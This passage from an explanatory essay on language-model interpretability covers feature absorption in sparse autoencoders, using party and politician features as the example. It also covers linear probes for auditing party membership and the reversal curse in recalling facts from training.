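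A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a party feature that doesn't activate for a politician in that party, because training penalizes using many features at once. Suppose the politician's activation is $p + o$, where $p$ stands for the party, $o$ for everything specific to the politician, and the two are at right angles with length 1. The SAE could use one feature for each, at a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$, or a single feature in the direction of $p + o$ with strength $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the single feature, and the party feature doesn't activate for this politician.

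Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features. When a specific feature appeared only together with a more general one, the SAE learned to switch the general one off whenever the specific one was present. When all four features appeared independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary size or the penalty strength did not remove it.

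If the same happens with parties, a party feature will tend to miss the names of the most famous members, because they are the most likely to have features of their own. The feature would then respond to obscure members of Congress but not to the party's presidents. Researchers haven't measured this on politicians yet, and absorption isn't inevitable. In Templeton and colleagues' prompt about Kobe Bryant, for example, features for both Bryant and the Lakers influenced the answer.

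A linear probe is a better starting point than a single SAE feature. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no SAE feature matched the probes at detecting first letters. To detect membership in a party, an auditor could train a probe to distinguish known members from equally famous politicians in other parties, then test it on names left out of training. The auditor could then look for every SAE feature whose direction has some component along the probe's, including features for single people. Removing only that component would test whether the model can still identify a politician's party without it.

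### Links that run in one direction

A model that can name a company's owner may be unable to name the company when given the owner. Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong and colleagues called this the reversal curse in a 2023 paper. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and then asked it who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The model gave the right name about 97 percent of the time when the training sentences had put the description before the name, but almost never when they had put the name first.

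"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This test is less controlled than the one with invented facts, because parents are usually more obscure than their famous children. Models can easily reverse a link stated in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in recalling facts from training.

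The assembly view could explain this. If MLP layers add facts about a name at its last token, training on sentences that begin with "Uriah Hawthorne" teaches the model what to add at that name, but not what to add at "*Abyssal Melodies*". The one-way edits by Meng and colleagues also fit this explanation.

Newer models can usually recall well-known facts in both directions. The recall test by Calderon and colleagues required correct answers to both the forward and reverse questions. Gemini 3 Pro passed it for most of the facts it had stored, though less often for facts from the least popular articles. The models they tested failed disproportionately often on the reverse questions.

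These results don't show that the newer models have overcome the reversal curse, because web pages often state a popular fact in both orders, and a model could have learned each direction from different sentences. Repeating the experiment with invented facts on a current model would test whether it can infer one direction from the other.

Asking who belongs to a party or alliance, or what an owner owns, also has many answers. A model asked to name a party's members will list the famous ones and omit an obscure mayor, even if it would correctly state the mayor's party when given the mayor's name. Similarly, the link may be readable from the model's activations at the mayor's name but absent from those at the party's name. An auditor who wants to find every member of a party therefore needs a list of names from outside the model and has to check the activations at each name.
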